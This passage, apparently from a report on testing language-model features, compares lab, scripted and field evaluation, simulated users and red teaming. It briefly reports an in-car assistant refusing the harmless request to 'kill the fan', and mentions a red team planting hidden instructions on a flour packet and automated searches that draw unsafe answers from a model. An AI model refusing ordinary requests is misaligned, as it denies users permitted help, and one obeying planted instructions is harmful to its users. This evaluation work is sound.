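Scores for the travel and television tasks were worse in field testing than with the script, while the score for the meals task was much better. NIST warns against comparing tasks with each other because each involved a different model. Comparing levels of testing within one task makes more sense but also has several problems.

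The overall field-testing scores include items that the script's scores don't, namely questionnaire answers, which the script can't have, and extra judgements by annotators. The scores for one of these judgements, on low-value information, were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications. Three unrelated applications are unlikely to be equally wordy, so these scores probably reflect the annotation more than the applications. The last column of the table leaves out the questionnaire answers and extra judgements, and the pattern remains, although the gap for television shrinks from 2.00 to 0.59.

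The pattern does not hold for every kind of failure. For broken rules alone, such as a revealed plot twist or a forbidden ingredient, the script produced worse scores than field testing for television (5.00 against 3.26) and meals (5.33 against 2.50). Field testing produced a slightly worse score only for travel (3.42 against 3.00). A team that cared mainly about forbidden ingredients would have learned more from the script in this pilot.

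The script was also very short. All eight meal prompts are about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, each with a change such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. One prompt is for them "the more raw, the better", a request few users are likely to make. An application that handled hamburgers badly would have failed most of the script. In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) intended the script only to confirm that an application did what its makers claimed, so it is not a fair example of what developers can write when they try to cover a feature thoroughly.

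Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, suggest three explanations for the odd result on meals. Field testers may have overlooked errors that annotators noticed, the model may perform poorly on automated single prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. Overlooked errors can't explain most of the gap, because annotators who read the field testers' dialogues gave them 3.56, still far below the script's 6.30. Single prompts are a plausible cause. Several lines of the script, such as one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant", only make sense as part of a conversation. If the application received that line without the earlier ones, it was unlikely to score well.

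But field testers overlooked some problems. They gave the television application the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, while annotators recorded broken rules in the same level of testing. Someone who hasn't seen a series may not realise they have just read its ending. Annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken a rule. Before NIST calibrated their judgements, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times.

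The field test also only approximated daily use. Testers typed into a chat window in what Schwartz and colleagues call quasi-real-world conditions, following instructions that began with phrases such as "Suppose you want to plan a meal". They supplied their own diets, favourite series and travel plans, which makes their inputs more realistic than the script, but they were not responding to needs as they arose in daily life. The questionnaire answers behind the examples came from only 19 field testers, compared with 51 red teamers, so one or two unusual field testers could change a score noticeably. NIST has not yet calculated margins of error.

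OpenAI, NIST and the MobileMaker researchers did not count how many failures appeared only with people's own inputs or only with designed ones. The MonitrLLM researchers had no designed set to compare with students' conversations.

NIST could isolate the effect of the inputs much better with the material it has. It could send the field testers' opening messages to the applications in the same way as the script, add an equal number of prompts written by people who had not seen those messages, and have annotators judge all the replies on the same five items without knowing where each prompt came from. Any remaining difference would come from the inputs. The field testers' messages would still be about imagined occasions, so the result would be evidence about letting users write the prompts, but only indirect evidence about collecting them in daily life.

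## What mobile usability, software testing and image recognition found earlier

The comparisons by OpenAI and NIST don't show how much the setting itself contributes. Researchers who test phones and other handheld devices have argued about this since the late 1990s. They count usability problems, or difficulties people have in operating a device, and ask whether testing a device where people use it finds enough additional problems to justify the effort. Their field data mostly come from single sessions with an observer present, not from EMA.

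### Nurses in a hospital and in a mock ward

MobileWard was an electronic patient record on a handheld computer, designed for nurses' morning rounds. It listed all the patients while the nurse was in the corridor and only those in the room once the nurse walked into one. Kjeldskov, Skov and colleagues tested it with 12 nurses, six in a usability lab and six in a Danish hospital, in *Is it Worth the Hassle?* (2004).

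For the lab test, the researchers furnished two rooms as wards with a hallway between them, and students played the patients. The nurses worked through set tasks in sessions of 20 to 40 minutes. In the hospital, the nurses did their usual rounds with real patients, without assigned tasks, for 15 minutes on average. The same analysts reviewed the recordings from both places.

| Severity | Problems in the lab | Problems in the hospital | All problems |
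|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Serious | 18 | 10 | 19 |
| Cosmetic | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 23 | 37 |

Planning and running the lab test took 34 person-hours, and the hospital test took 65. The hospital sessions were shorter, but planning, travel, the portable cameras and setting up real data accounted for the extra hours. Kjeldskov and colleagues concluded that going to the hospital had added very little.

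Part of the gap comes from how the sessions ran. The lab nurses had more time to run into problems, and none of the six hospital nurses used the note-taking function, so they couldn't have trouble with it. Problems in a rarely used function deserve little weight, but six nurses are too few to show that this one is rarely used. If 39% of nurses used it on a typical round, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the six did.

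Kjeldskov and colleagues acknowledge that the lab may have produced problems nurses would never have at work, and that their data can't show whether it did. The device's pen may be an example. Only nurses in the lab chose to use it, and most of them had trouble finding somewhere to put it between tasks.

The two groups also differed in how often they had the same problem. The automatic switch between patient lists confused all six hospital nurses but only one in the lab. A tester with only the lab results would probably have put this problem near the bottom of the list. The one problem unique to the hospital was that some nurses weren't sure whether the system had saved what they entered. Nurses in the lab had little reason to worry about that because they were taking the temperatures of students, not real patients.

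The 65 hours spent on the hospital test would have been enough to test about 17 nurses in the lab instead of six. About half of the lab test's 34 hours went on planning and setup, which leaves some 17 hours for the six nurses, and a larger group would have needed that setup only once. With 17 nurses, a problem that affects one nurse in ten would have had an 83% chance of turning up, compared with 47% with six. But a larger lab group wouldn't reveal a problem that arises only with real patients.

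Neither test could reveal failures in detecting where the nurse was, because a researcher triggered the switch by hand from a second device. An EMA study in which a person stands in for the model has the same limitation. It collects inputs, but developers must then run the model on them to learn how it fails.

### Why later studies disagreed

Ten years later, two of the same researchers reviewed the responses in *Was it Worth the Hassle?* (Kjeldskov and Skov, 2014). They found 16 papers that compared lab and field tests, none of which repeated the original experiment.

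Kaikkonen, Kekäläinen and colleagues (2005), in *Usability Testing of Mobile Applications*, tested a consumer application for transferring files with 40 people, half of them in a lab and half in a city. They found the same problems in both places, though not equally often, and the field test took twice as long. Duh, Tan and Chen (2006), in *Usability evaluation for mobile device*, compared people using a phone in a lab with people using one in a real-life situation, and found significant differences in how frequent and how severe the problems were. Nielsen and colleagues (2006), who tested a mobile system with apprentices from a technical school, put their answer in the title, *It's Worth the Hassle!*

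The settings explain much of the disagreement:

| Study | Lab | Field | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kjeldskov and colleagues | Mock ward with students as patients | Hospital ward | 36 in the lab, 23 in the field |
| Kaikkonen and colleagues | Usability lab | City centre at rush hour | The same ones, at different frequencies |
| Duh and colleagues | Seats at a table | Train | More in the field |
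| Nielsen and colleagues | Seats at a table | Warehouse at a technical school | More in the field |

In both studies that found more problems in the field, the lab test took place at a table. Kjeldskov and Skov point out that the school warehouse used by Nielsen and colleagues was itself a controlled simulation, much like their own mock ward. Nielsen and colleagues therefore showed that testing in a realistic copy of a workplace reveals more than testing at a table, which is compatible with the MobileWard study's finding that a realistic copy can reveal as much as the real place. Kjeldskov and Skov are defending their own paper, but they seem to be right on this point.

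File transfer fits too, since the task probably depends very little on where the user is standing.

Chance also affects the results when groups are small. Suppose a problem affects one person in ten, wherever they are. If two groups of six test the device in the same room, there is about a 50% chance that exactly one group will find it. Several such problems could make two equally good tests look very different.

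Rogers and colleagues (2007), in *Why It's Worth the Hassle*, objected to the measures themselves. Kjeldskov and Skov summarise the paper as arguing that lab methods miss the complexity of the places where people use technology. Even the time of year affected people's experience. This argument supports longer field studies, but it provides no count of problems to compare with the other studies. By 2014 Kjeldskov and Skov largely agreed. They recommended long field studies with little control by researchers, and advised against comparing methods by the number of usability problems found.

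These counts probably understate how much the setting matters for a language-model feature. MobileWard had the same screens in both buildings, so a confusing menu would confuse users in either one. For a recipe feature, bad light and a cluttered shelf are part of the input, so the software's task is harder in some kitchens than in others.

### A football match and a projected crowd

Sun and May (2013), in *A Comparison of Field-Based and Lab-Based Experiments to Evaluate User Experience*, tested a phone guide for sports spectators. Eighteen people used it at a local football competition. Another 18 used a very similar version in a lab, where the researchers projected an athletics meeting onto the front wall, played crowd noise and put up large posters of an audience.

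The researchers counted 42 usability problems in the lab and 35 at the stadium. However, the lab group had five tasks and the stadium group had four, so the number of problems per task was nearly the same, at 8.4 and 8.8.

People at the stadium worried that the text was too small to read in bright sunlight. People in the lab also raised the problem of reading it in an open stadium. They had all been to a large sports event in the past six months and could presumably picture the difficulty. Asking people who know a setting well is therefore an easy way to learn what might go wrong there. But it doesn't produce test inputs, such as the photos with glare that a developer would need to test an image model.

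In the stadium test, participants also noticed that some details about the players didn't match what they could see on the pitch, and they began to question the rest of the guide's information. A language-model feature can have the same problem. Someone standing outside a locked shop knows at once that the opening hours it gave are wrong, while a grader at a desk would have to look them up.

The opinions participants gave also depended on where they were. At the stadium they talked freely, and some forgot they were in a study until a researcher reminded them. In the lab they were more polite and said they felt uncomfortable criticising the guide. One man called his experience fine, but when the researchers showed him cards with cartoon faces, he picked one and talked at length about how much effort it took to personalise the guide.

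Overall, though, people reacted more negatively in the lab, often to fonts and colours. The excitement of the match seems to have improved the experience at the stadium. A user's rating of a recipe may similarly depend on whether they enjoyed their guests' company. This is another reason to grade field outputs against a written criterion and keep the rating as separate evidence.

### Typing in daily life

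Reyal, Zhai and Kristensson (2015) came much closer to EMA in *Performance and User Experience of Touchscreen and Gesture Keyboards in a Lab Setting and in the Wild*. They compared tapping letters on a phone with sliding a finger from letter to letter. One study was a ten-session lab experiment. In the other, an app on participants' own Android phones periodically sampled their typing and how they experienced it during everyday activities for four weeks.

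Average typing speeds ranged from 28 to 39 words per minute, depending on the method and the person's experience, and 1.0% to 3.6% of characters were still wrong at the end. Tapping with two thumbs was particularly effective when people could concentrate, as was sliding one thumb when they were on the move.

Posture and divided attention seem to account for that difference, and researchers can reproduce both in a lab by asking people to type with one hand while they walk. But they first have to know that people type this way, and a lab experiment can't show how often they do. A test split equally between walking and sitting would give the wrong overall error rate for someone who mostly types sitting down.

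The researchers also stressed errors with words that the keyboard's dictionary lacks. People's own messages are full of such words, including nicknames and street names, but sentences supplied by an experimenter contain them only if the experimenter thinks to include them. These errors also affect language-model features, which receive the text after the keyboard has corrected it. If the keyboard changes a friend's surname to the name of a vegetable, the recipe feature receives the wrong word.

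### Why software fails only after release

In software engineering, a field failure is a failure that users encounter after release because testing missed the fault behind it. In *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017) analysed bug reports from five applications to find out why testing misses these faults. They judged that about 70% of the faults were inherently hard to detect before release and that better testing could reasonably have caught the rest.

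They gave four reasons why testers miss the hard ones. All four have counterparts in a language-model feature:

| Reason | Possible example in a recipe feature | Would field collection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can't recreate the conditions | The model's provider has withdrawn the version that failed | Only by showing that the failure happened |
| Testers don't know about a condition in the application | People photograph a takeaway menu instead of a fridge | Yes, if participants do it |
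| Testers don't know about a condition in its surroundings | Another app has pasted hidden formatting into the message | Yes, if the record keeps the raw input |
| There are too many combinations to test | A dark photo, a vegetarian setting and a request in two languages | Yes, by showing which combinations occur |

Of the earlier findings, the one about combinations of conditions probably applies most strongly to language-model features. With ten kinds of lighting, ten dietary settings, ten ways of phrasing a request and ten kinds of kitchen, there are 10,000 combinations to test. The 504 inputs in the earlier example could cover at most about 5% of them, but they would tend to fall on the combinations people use most, which is an advantage over picking 504 at random.

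Bug reports cover only failures that a user noticed and bothered to describe, and this weakness is worse for language models. People usually notice when a program crashes, but they can easily miss a wrong cooking time in a recipe. The students in the MonitrLLM study sometimes gave high ratings to conversations that contained errors. A team that repeated Gazzola and colleagues' analysis on its own support queue would therefore mostly learn about failures that are easy to see.

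### Photos by people who can't see the screen

VizWiz, the collection of blind people's photos and questions described at the start, comes from a phone app that people used for their own purposes. A user took a photo, recorded a spoken question about it and received an answer, usually from a crowd worker. Researchers later built the dataset from questions that users had agreed to share, so it is closer to a donated production log than to EMA. Because people supplied the answers, the app could collect realistic questions years before a model could have answered them.

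The photographers couldn't see the picture and wanted to know the answer, unlike the crowd workers who wrote the questions for VQA. A lab could reproduce the first difference by inviting blind people to photograph objects on a table, but the researchers would choose the objects and so largely determine what people could ask.

Even a better model can't answer a question when the photo doesn't contain the answer. If someone asks for the expiry date and the photo shows the back of the carton, a good output says that the date isn't visible and suggests turning the carton round. If every question in a designed test set has an answer, a model earns no credit for doing this, and one that always guesses may even score higher. The tester needs the bad photo and a criterion that accepts "I can't see it" as correct.

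### Which parts of a setting a lab can copy

Light, noise, walking and a crowded room are fairly easy to copy in a lab once designers know they matter. The mock ward and the indoor stadium copied such conditions well, but their designers had visited the real places first. Kjeldskov and colleagues took the nurses' tasks from a field study on a hospital ward, and Sun and May carried out seven field studies at sports events before building their prototypes. The comparison of 34 hours for the lab tests with 65 for the field tests leaves out this earlier work, so it understates the time a team starting from nothing would need to test in a lab.

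Real consequences are harder to reproduce. Researchers can tell a nurse to treat a student as a patient, but failing to save the student's temperature won't endanger anyone. A recipe study could reproduce some consequences by having participants cook and eat what the feature suggests.

A lab test can't reproduce people's own choice of what to ask, because the researcher supplies the task. At most, it can reuse requests that people have already made elsewhere. The freedom to choose separates VizWiz from VQA, and it also explains why the hospital nurses never opened the note-taking function. It can make a field test look worse, since people who choose their own tasks skip whole parts of a product.

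The usability studies differ on whether field testing finds problems that lab testing misses, but the MobileWard, file-transfer and train studies all found that some problems were more common in one setting than in the other. For a team that already has a long list of possible failures, learning how often each one occurs may be a better reason to test in the field than finding new ones. Someone who has tested the recipe feature at a desk may know that it confuses spinach with chard, but not whether this spoils one dinner in ten or one in 10,000.

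## Whether generated inputs, simulated users or red teams can replace field collection

The 40-person field study in the earlier example takes two weeks, plus recruitment and a pilot, and produces 504 inputs. It also involves asking people to photograph the inside of their homes. A language model can write 504 recipe requests in minutes, without consent forms, and another 504 for the next version. Developers who have overlooked dark kitchens can ask the model what tends to go wrong with photos of fridges, and it will very likely mention poor lighting. In a direct comparison, Petri's artificial conversations ranked models almost exactly as real messages did.

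Judging the outputs takes longer than generating the inputs. If a person needs five minutes to judge each output, 900 outputs take 75 hours. Teams that generate tests in bulk therefore usually have a model judge the outputs too, and its mistakes affect the test results.

### Searching for inputs that fail

Crashes are the easiest failures to look for because software can detect them without a judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Limits*, had a language model write small programs that each produced a batch of odd inputs for a text box in a phone app, such as negative font sizes. On 36 text boxes with known crash bugs, their tool triggered 78% of the bugs, more than twice as many as the best existing method. It also found 37 new crashes in 131 apps, and developers confirmed and fixed 28 of them.

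A recipe that ignores the user's dietary needs doesn't crash anything. Sorokin and colleagues deal with this kind of failure in STELLAR-D, the diversity-seeking method in their comparison of automatic tests. For a car's navigation assistant, it works like this:

1. The designer lists the features of a request and the values each can take. Some describe content (type of venue, cuisine, minimum rating), some describe style (politeness, slang), and some add disturbances such as missing words or an "eh".
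2. The program picks 20 combinations at random, and a language model turns each into a request. "Bar, Italian, rated 4, polite" becomes "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
3. The assistant answers, and the program scores the wording of the answer and how well the venue fits the request.
4. The program favours the combinations that led to poor answers. It swaps feature values between them and changes a few at random to produce new requests.
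5. The cycle repeats for two hours, which allows about 900 tests.

A search that rewards only poor answers tends to produce variations on failures it has already found. STELLAR-D therefore keeps an archive of failed requests and gives each new request *x* a second score, its distance from the most similar request in the archive *A*:

*d*(*x*) = min dist(*x*, *a*), over all *a* in *A*.

The search then looks for requests that get a poor answer and have a large *d*. It also replaces some of the weakest candidates with new ones. In the greedy version, it draws several random replacements and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

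Sorokin and colleagues tried this on five systems, including two industrial ones from BMW. The table gives averages over the models they tested, and the "diversified" columns show the greedy version. The last three columns show how many of the known groups of similar failures each method reached when the researchers compared equal numbers of failures.

| System | Failures per run, diversified | Failures per run, random | Groups reached, search for failures only | Groups reached, diversified | Groups reached, random |
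|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chat models | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| Car control, BMW | 147 | 144 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Searching only for failures usually found the most of them, such as 196 per run on BMW's navigation system. Searching for diversity as well found fewer failures but a wider range. Both kinds of search mostly beat random generation and a combinatorial method that covers combinations of four features. There were two exceptions, both for the diversified search. On the open-source car controls, it found fewer failures than the combinatorial method, which found 57 per run. On BMW's car controls, it was hardly better than random generation.

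Averaged over all five systems, diversified search and random generation both reached 78% of the groups, so the failures diversified search found were no more varied. But it found more of them, so a full two-hour run probably reaches more groups than a random run, although the researchers did not report that count.

A BMW expert with seven years' experience of conversational assistants also reviewed the failures from one car-control system and considered all six types realistic. In one type, which a developer at a desk could easily have missed, the assistant refused to "kill the fan", probably because a safety filter classified the slang as a threat.

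STELLAR-D found the failure with slang because someone had put slang on its list of features. The navigation list has 13 features and allows 11.7 million combinations, but none of them covers a child shouting from the back seat or a driver who stops halfway through a request because the traffic lights have changed. Drivers speak to the real navigation assistant, but Sorokin and colleagues tested it with text to limit the effect of speech-recognition errors. They imitated some of those errors by swapping in words that sound alike, but they didn't simulate road noise. A designer can add only features they know about. For the navigation tests, the researchers took the style features partly from real users' interactions, so their generator relied on some observation of real use.

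The groups in the table have the same limitation. They contain only failures that one of the methods found, so 99% doesn't mean the search found nearly everything that can go wrong.

The model that judged the wording of the navigation answers agreed only moderately with people (an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect). A search that rewards poor scores will also tend to select requests that the judge wrongly marks as failures. A tester should have a person check a random sample of the failures before giving the list to developers.

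### Simulated users

A generated request is a single message, but many failures appear only later in a conversation. Developers therefore also have language models play the user and respond to the feature's output. Several recent studies have compared these simulated users with people.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play airline or shop customers in 165 tasks, and then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

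Their index of likeness averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match, and one for how closely the users' ratings match. If a behaviour has frequency *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, its score is

200 × min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*),

which is 100 when the two are equal. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. Politeness appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's, for a score of 48. The best simulator reached 76.0 on the whole index, while people compared with other people reached 92.7.

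Simulators also tended to give their details immediately. A simulated customer might include a full name, an email address and an order number in the first message, while a real one would say only that they need help with a return. This would make an agent that is bad at asking for missing information look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct such habits in one simulator with a more detailed prompt. Some behaviours became more like people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

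These people were playing a part for pay, so even the human side of the comparison isn't field data. The same is true of *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), in which participants in four countries did shopping tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 24.5% of 45 failed conversations with people. With people, the user was usually responsible, often through a misunderstanding or a half-followed instruction. A developer who relied on the simulator would work on the agent's execution and not learn that users find the agent confusing.

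The simulator also matched some groups of speakers less closely than others. Its success rates differed from those of speakers of Standard American English by 11.7 percentage points on average, and from those of speakers of African American Vernacular English by 20.3. Chance probably accounts for some of these gaps, because the researchers sorted the tasks by how often the simulator succeeded in five runs, and it may have failed some tasks all five times by bad luck. That kind of chance can't explain the difference between the two groups, because both worked from the same pool of tasks.

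*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared real users with 24 simulators pursuing the same goals. The real conversations, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing, came from WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI's researchers also used. A model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The difference between two groups was measured by how they were spread across the clusters, with 0 meaning identical distributions. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, differed from real users by 0.25 for coding and 0.47 for writing. On the coding tasks, it missed terse, businesslike users and added greetings and thanks that real users seldom include. Mixing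 conversations from Gemini and GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap slightly.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in 1,000 conversations on 16 subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the seven simulators wrote at least twice as much, and GPT-5.2 with a detailed persona wrote 2,102 words.

In *SWE-Together* (2026), by contrast, four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because any one polite, thorough user is believable, and the problem shows only when nearly all of them are polite and thorough. Reading a few simulated conversations is therefore a weak test of whether simulated users as a group behave like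 real ones.

Simulators can also react to the wrong things. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated users' replies in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of the challenges and 8.2% of the endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both. Its pushback depended on whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator refuted the view it was supposed to hold. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back far too often overall. A team therefore has to test the simulator it plans to use, even if it is based on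 a newer or stronger model.

In sales conversations, the difference between simulated and real customers affects the outcome. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulators with 2,790 real sales conversations. After a pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers.

*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Michigan, KAIST and Microsoft Research, simulates users more carefully. It gives the simulated user a map of the concepts needed to understand an answer and a record of how well the user knows each one. The simulated user learns only when the assistant teaches it something. A good explanation raises its knowledge of a concept by one level, but only as far as its grasp of the underlying concepts allows, and too much new material at once slows progress.

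Lee and colleagues checked KnowSim, a user simulator, against 705 sessions in which people discussed mathematics or specialist questions with an assistant. Where people showed a clear difference between two assistants or teaching styles, KnowSim agreed on the direction 73% of the time in mathematics and 74% for the specialist questions. It was right in all 13 comparisons for novices in mathematics, but did no better than chance for intermediate users. It also agreed with people's ratings of the interaction slightly more often than the best simpler simulator (77% to 73%), a difference of one comparison out of 22. Lee and colleagues warn against substituting it for studies with people.

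All these simulators were given a goal, either a task from a benchmark, a question from a dataset or the purpose of a real person's conversation, and the studies measured how they pursued it. None of the studies tested whether a simulator would produce such a goal without being given it. Users' own goals are the main thing a field study provides to a team trying to find out what people will ask of a new feature.

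### What red teams reach

People in a field study of a recipe feature mostly want to make dinner, so they won't try to get instructions for a poison, and very few will photograph a wild mushroom. Suppose the feature gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 uses. A study with 504 inputs would almost certainly miss this, but at 10,000 recipes a day it would happen about every ten days. A field study could find the failure only by giving a participant the dangerous advice.

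A red team can list the worst things a recipe feature could do, such as recommending an unsafe way to bottle vegetables, and then look for inputs that cause them. Its members can also play people who would never join a study, such as someone who sticks a note with hidden instructions for the model on a packet of flour.

Software can do part of this work. Sorokin and colleagues' safety tests used requests for help with things like wrecking a neighbour's car. In two hours, the search for failures alone drew an average of 155 unsafe answers from the model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 21 for random generation.

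As with OpenAI's challenging prompts, these numbers don't show how often users will meet a failure. *Reality Check*, by Schwartz and colleagues, proposes that people who know the setting should first help define what matters there, and that this should guide both the red team and the field test. Security specialists may know many ways around a filter but nothing about bottling vegetables, so it makes sense to include a cook in a red team that tests advice on the subject.

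### Using field inputs to improve generated ones

A small field study can supply input features that a generator lacks. If a participant types with one hand while holding a baby, the tester can add "typed with one hand" to the list of features, and the generator can combine it with every ingredient and dietary setting. Liu, Chen and colleagues similarly gave their model examples from online issue reports, which describe failures users have encountered.

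Real examples correct only some of a simulator's errors. Huang showed the GPT-6 Luna simulator how real users had replied in similar situations. The simulator's overall rate of pushback moved closer to that of real users, but it still pushed back equally often whether the assistant had disagreed or agreed. Examples may therefore be more useful for making generated requests sound like real ones than for making simulated users react as real users do.

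Field inputs can also show how realistic the generated ones are. Liu, Yun and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of percentages. With invented numbers for the length of recipe requests:

| Length | Field | Generated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 words | 60% | 10% | 50 |
| 5 to 15 words | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| Over 15 words | 10% | 40% | 30 |

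The distance is (50 + 20 + 30)/2, or 50%, so half the generated requests would have to change category to match the field sample. Two groups of real people also differ, so the tester should split the participants at random into halves and measure the distance between them. If the halves differ by only 8%, the generator clearly has a problem, but if they differ by 45%, the field sample is too small to tell.

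Testers can combine field and generated inputs to estimate a failure rate. Field inputs show what share of real use each input type makes up, but they often include only three or four examples of a type. A generator can supply 200 more, which gives a much steadier failure rate for that type. The tester multiplies each type's share by its failure rate and adds the results to get the overall rate. To check whether the generated inputs are as hard as real ones, the tester applies their failure rates to the 504 field inputs. If the rates predict 40 failures and the graders counted 58, the generated inputs are too easy.

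Zhou and colleagues recommend dividing the work in a similar way for conversations. A team can use simulated users to compare many versions of an agent, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Choosing a method

An EMA study is expensive mainly because of staff time, and participants' time is a small part of the cost. If each of the 1,260 answers in the example takes two minutes, participants spend 42 hours in total, which costs $840 at the $20 an hour that Lee and colleagues paid. Asking 40 people to do tasks in a chat window takes even less time, since Seshadri and colleagues' participants needed only 35 to 40 minutes each.

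The costs below are rough estimates for a small team, apart from the two-hour search runs.

| Stage | Question | Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | New input types | EMA with a prototype, or with a person playing the model; then generated variants | 40 participants for 2 weeks; 2 staff for 6 to 8 weeks |
| Before release | Frequency | Randomly timed requests in the same study, for a rough figure | 1 extra grader for a week |
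| Before release | Severe failures | Red team and search-based generation | 3 to 5 people for 1 to 2 weeks; 2 hours per search run |
| Pilot | New input types | EMA with the working feature and new participants | 20 to 40 participants for 1 to 2 weeks; 2 staff for a month |
| Pilot | Frequency | Random sample of the pilot's logs, asking some users about their goals | 2 people for 1 to 2 weeks |
| Pilot | Severe failures | Red team on the complete product, with its real tools and settings | 3 to 5 people for a week |
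| After release | New input types | Random sample of logs; EMA for requests that people never send | 1 or 2 people for a week; EMA as in the pilot |
| After release | Frequency | Random sample of logs, or replaying them on the next model | 1 or 2 people for a few days per release |
| After release | Severe failures | Red team after each major change; user complaints; automatic search of the logs | 2 or 3 people for a few days per change |

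Some products never have usable logs, for instance because all data stays on the phone or the company has promised not to keep photos. The pilot rows still apply to these products after release.

A team that has run one field study can test whether it needs another by collecting a week of inputs from ten new people and scoring the generator against them, as it would score a designed test set. If nearly all the inputs and failures belong to types the generator produces, the team can probably rely on the generator until the product or its users change.
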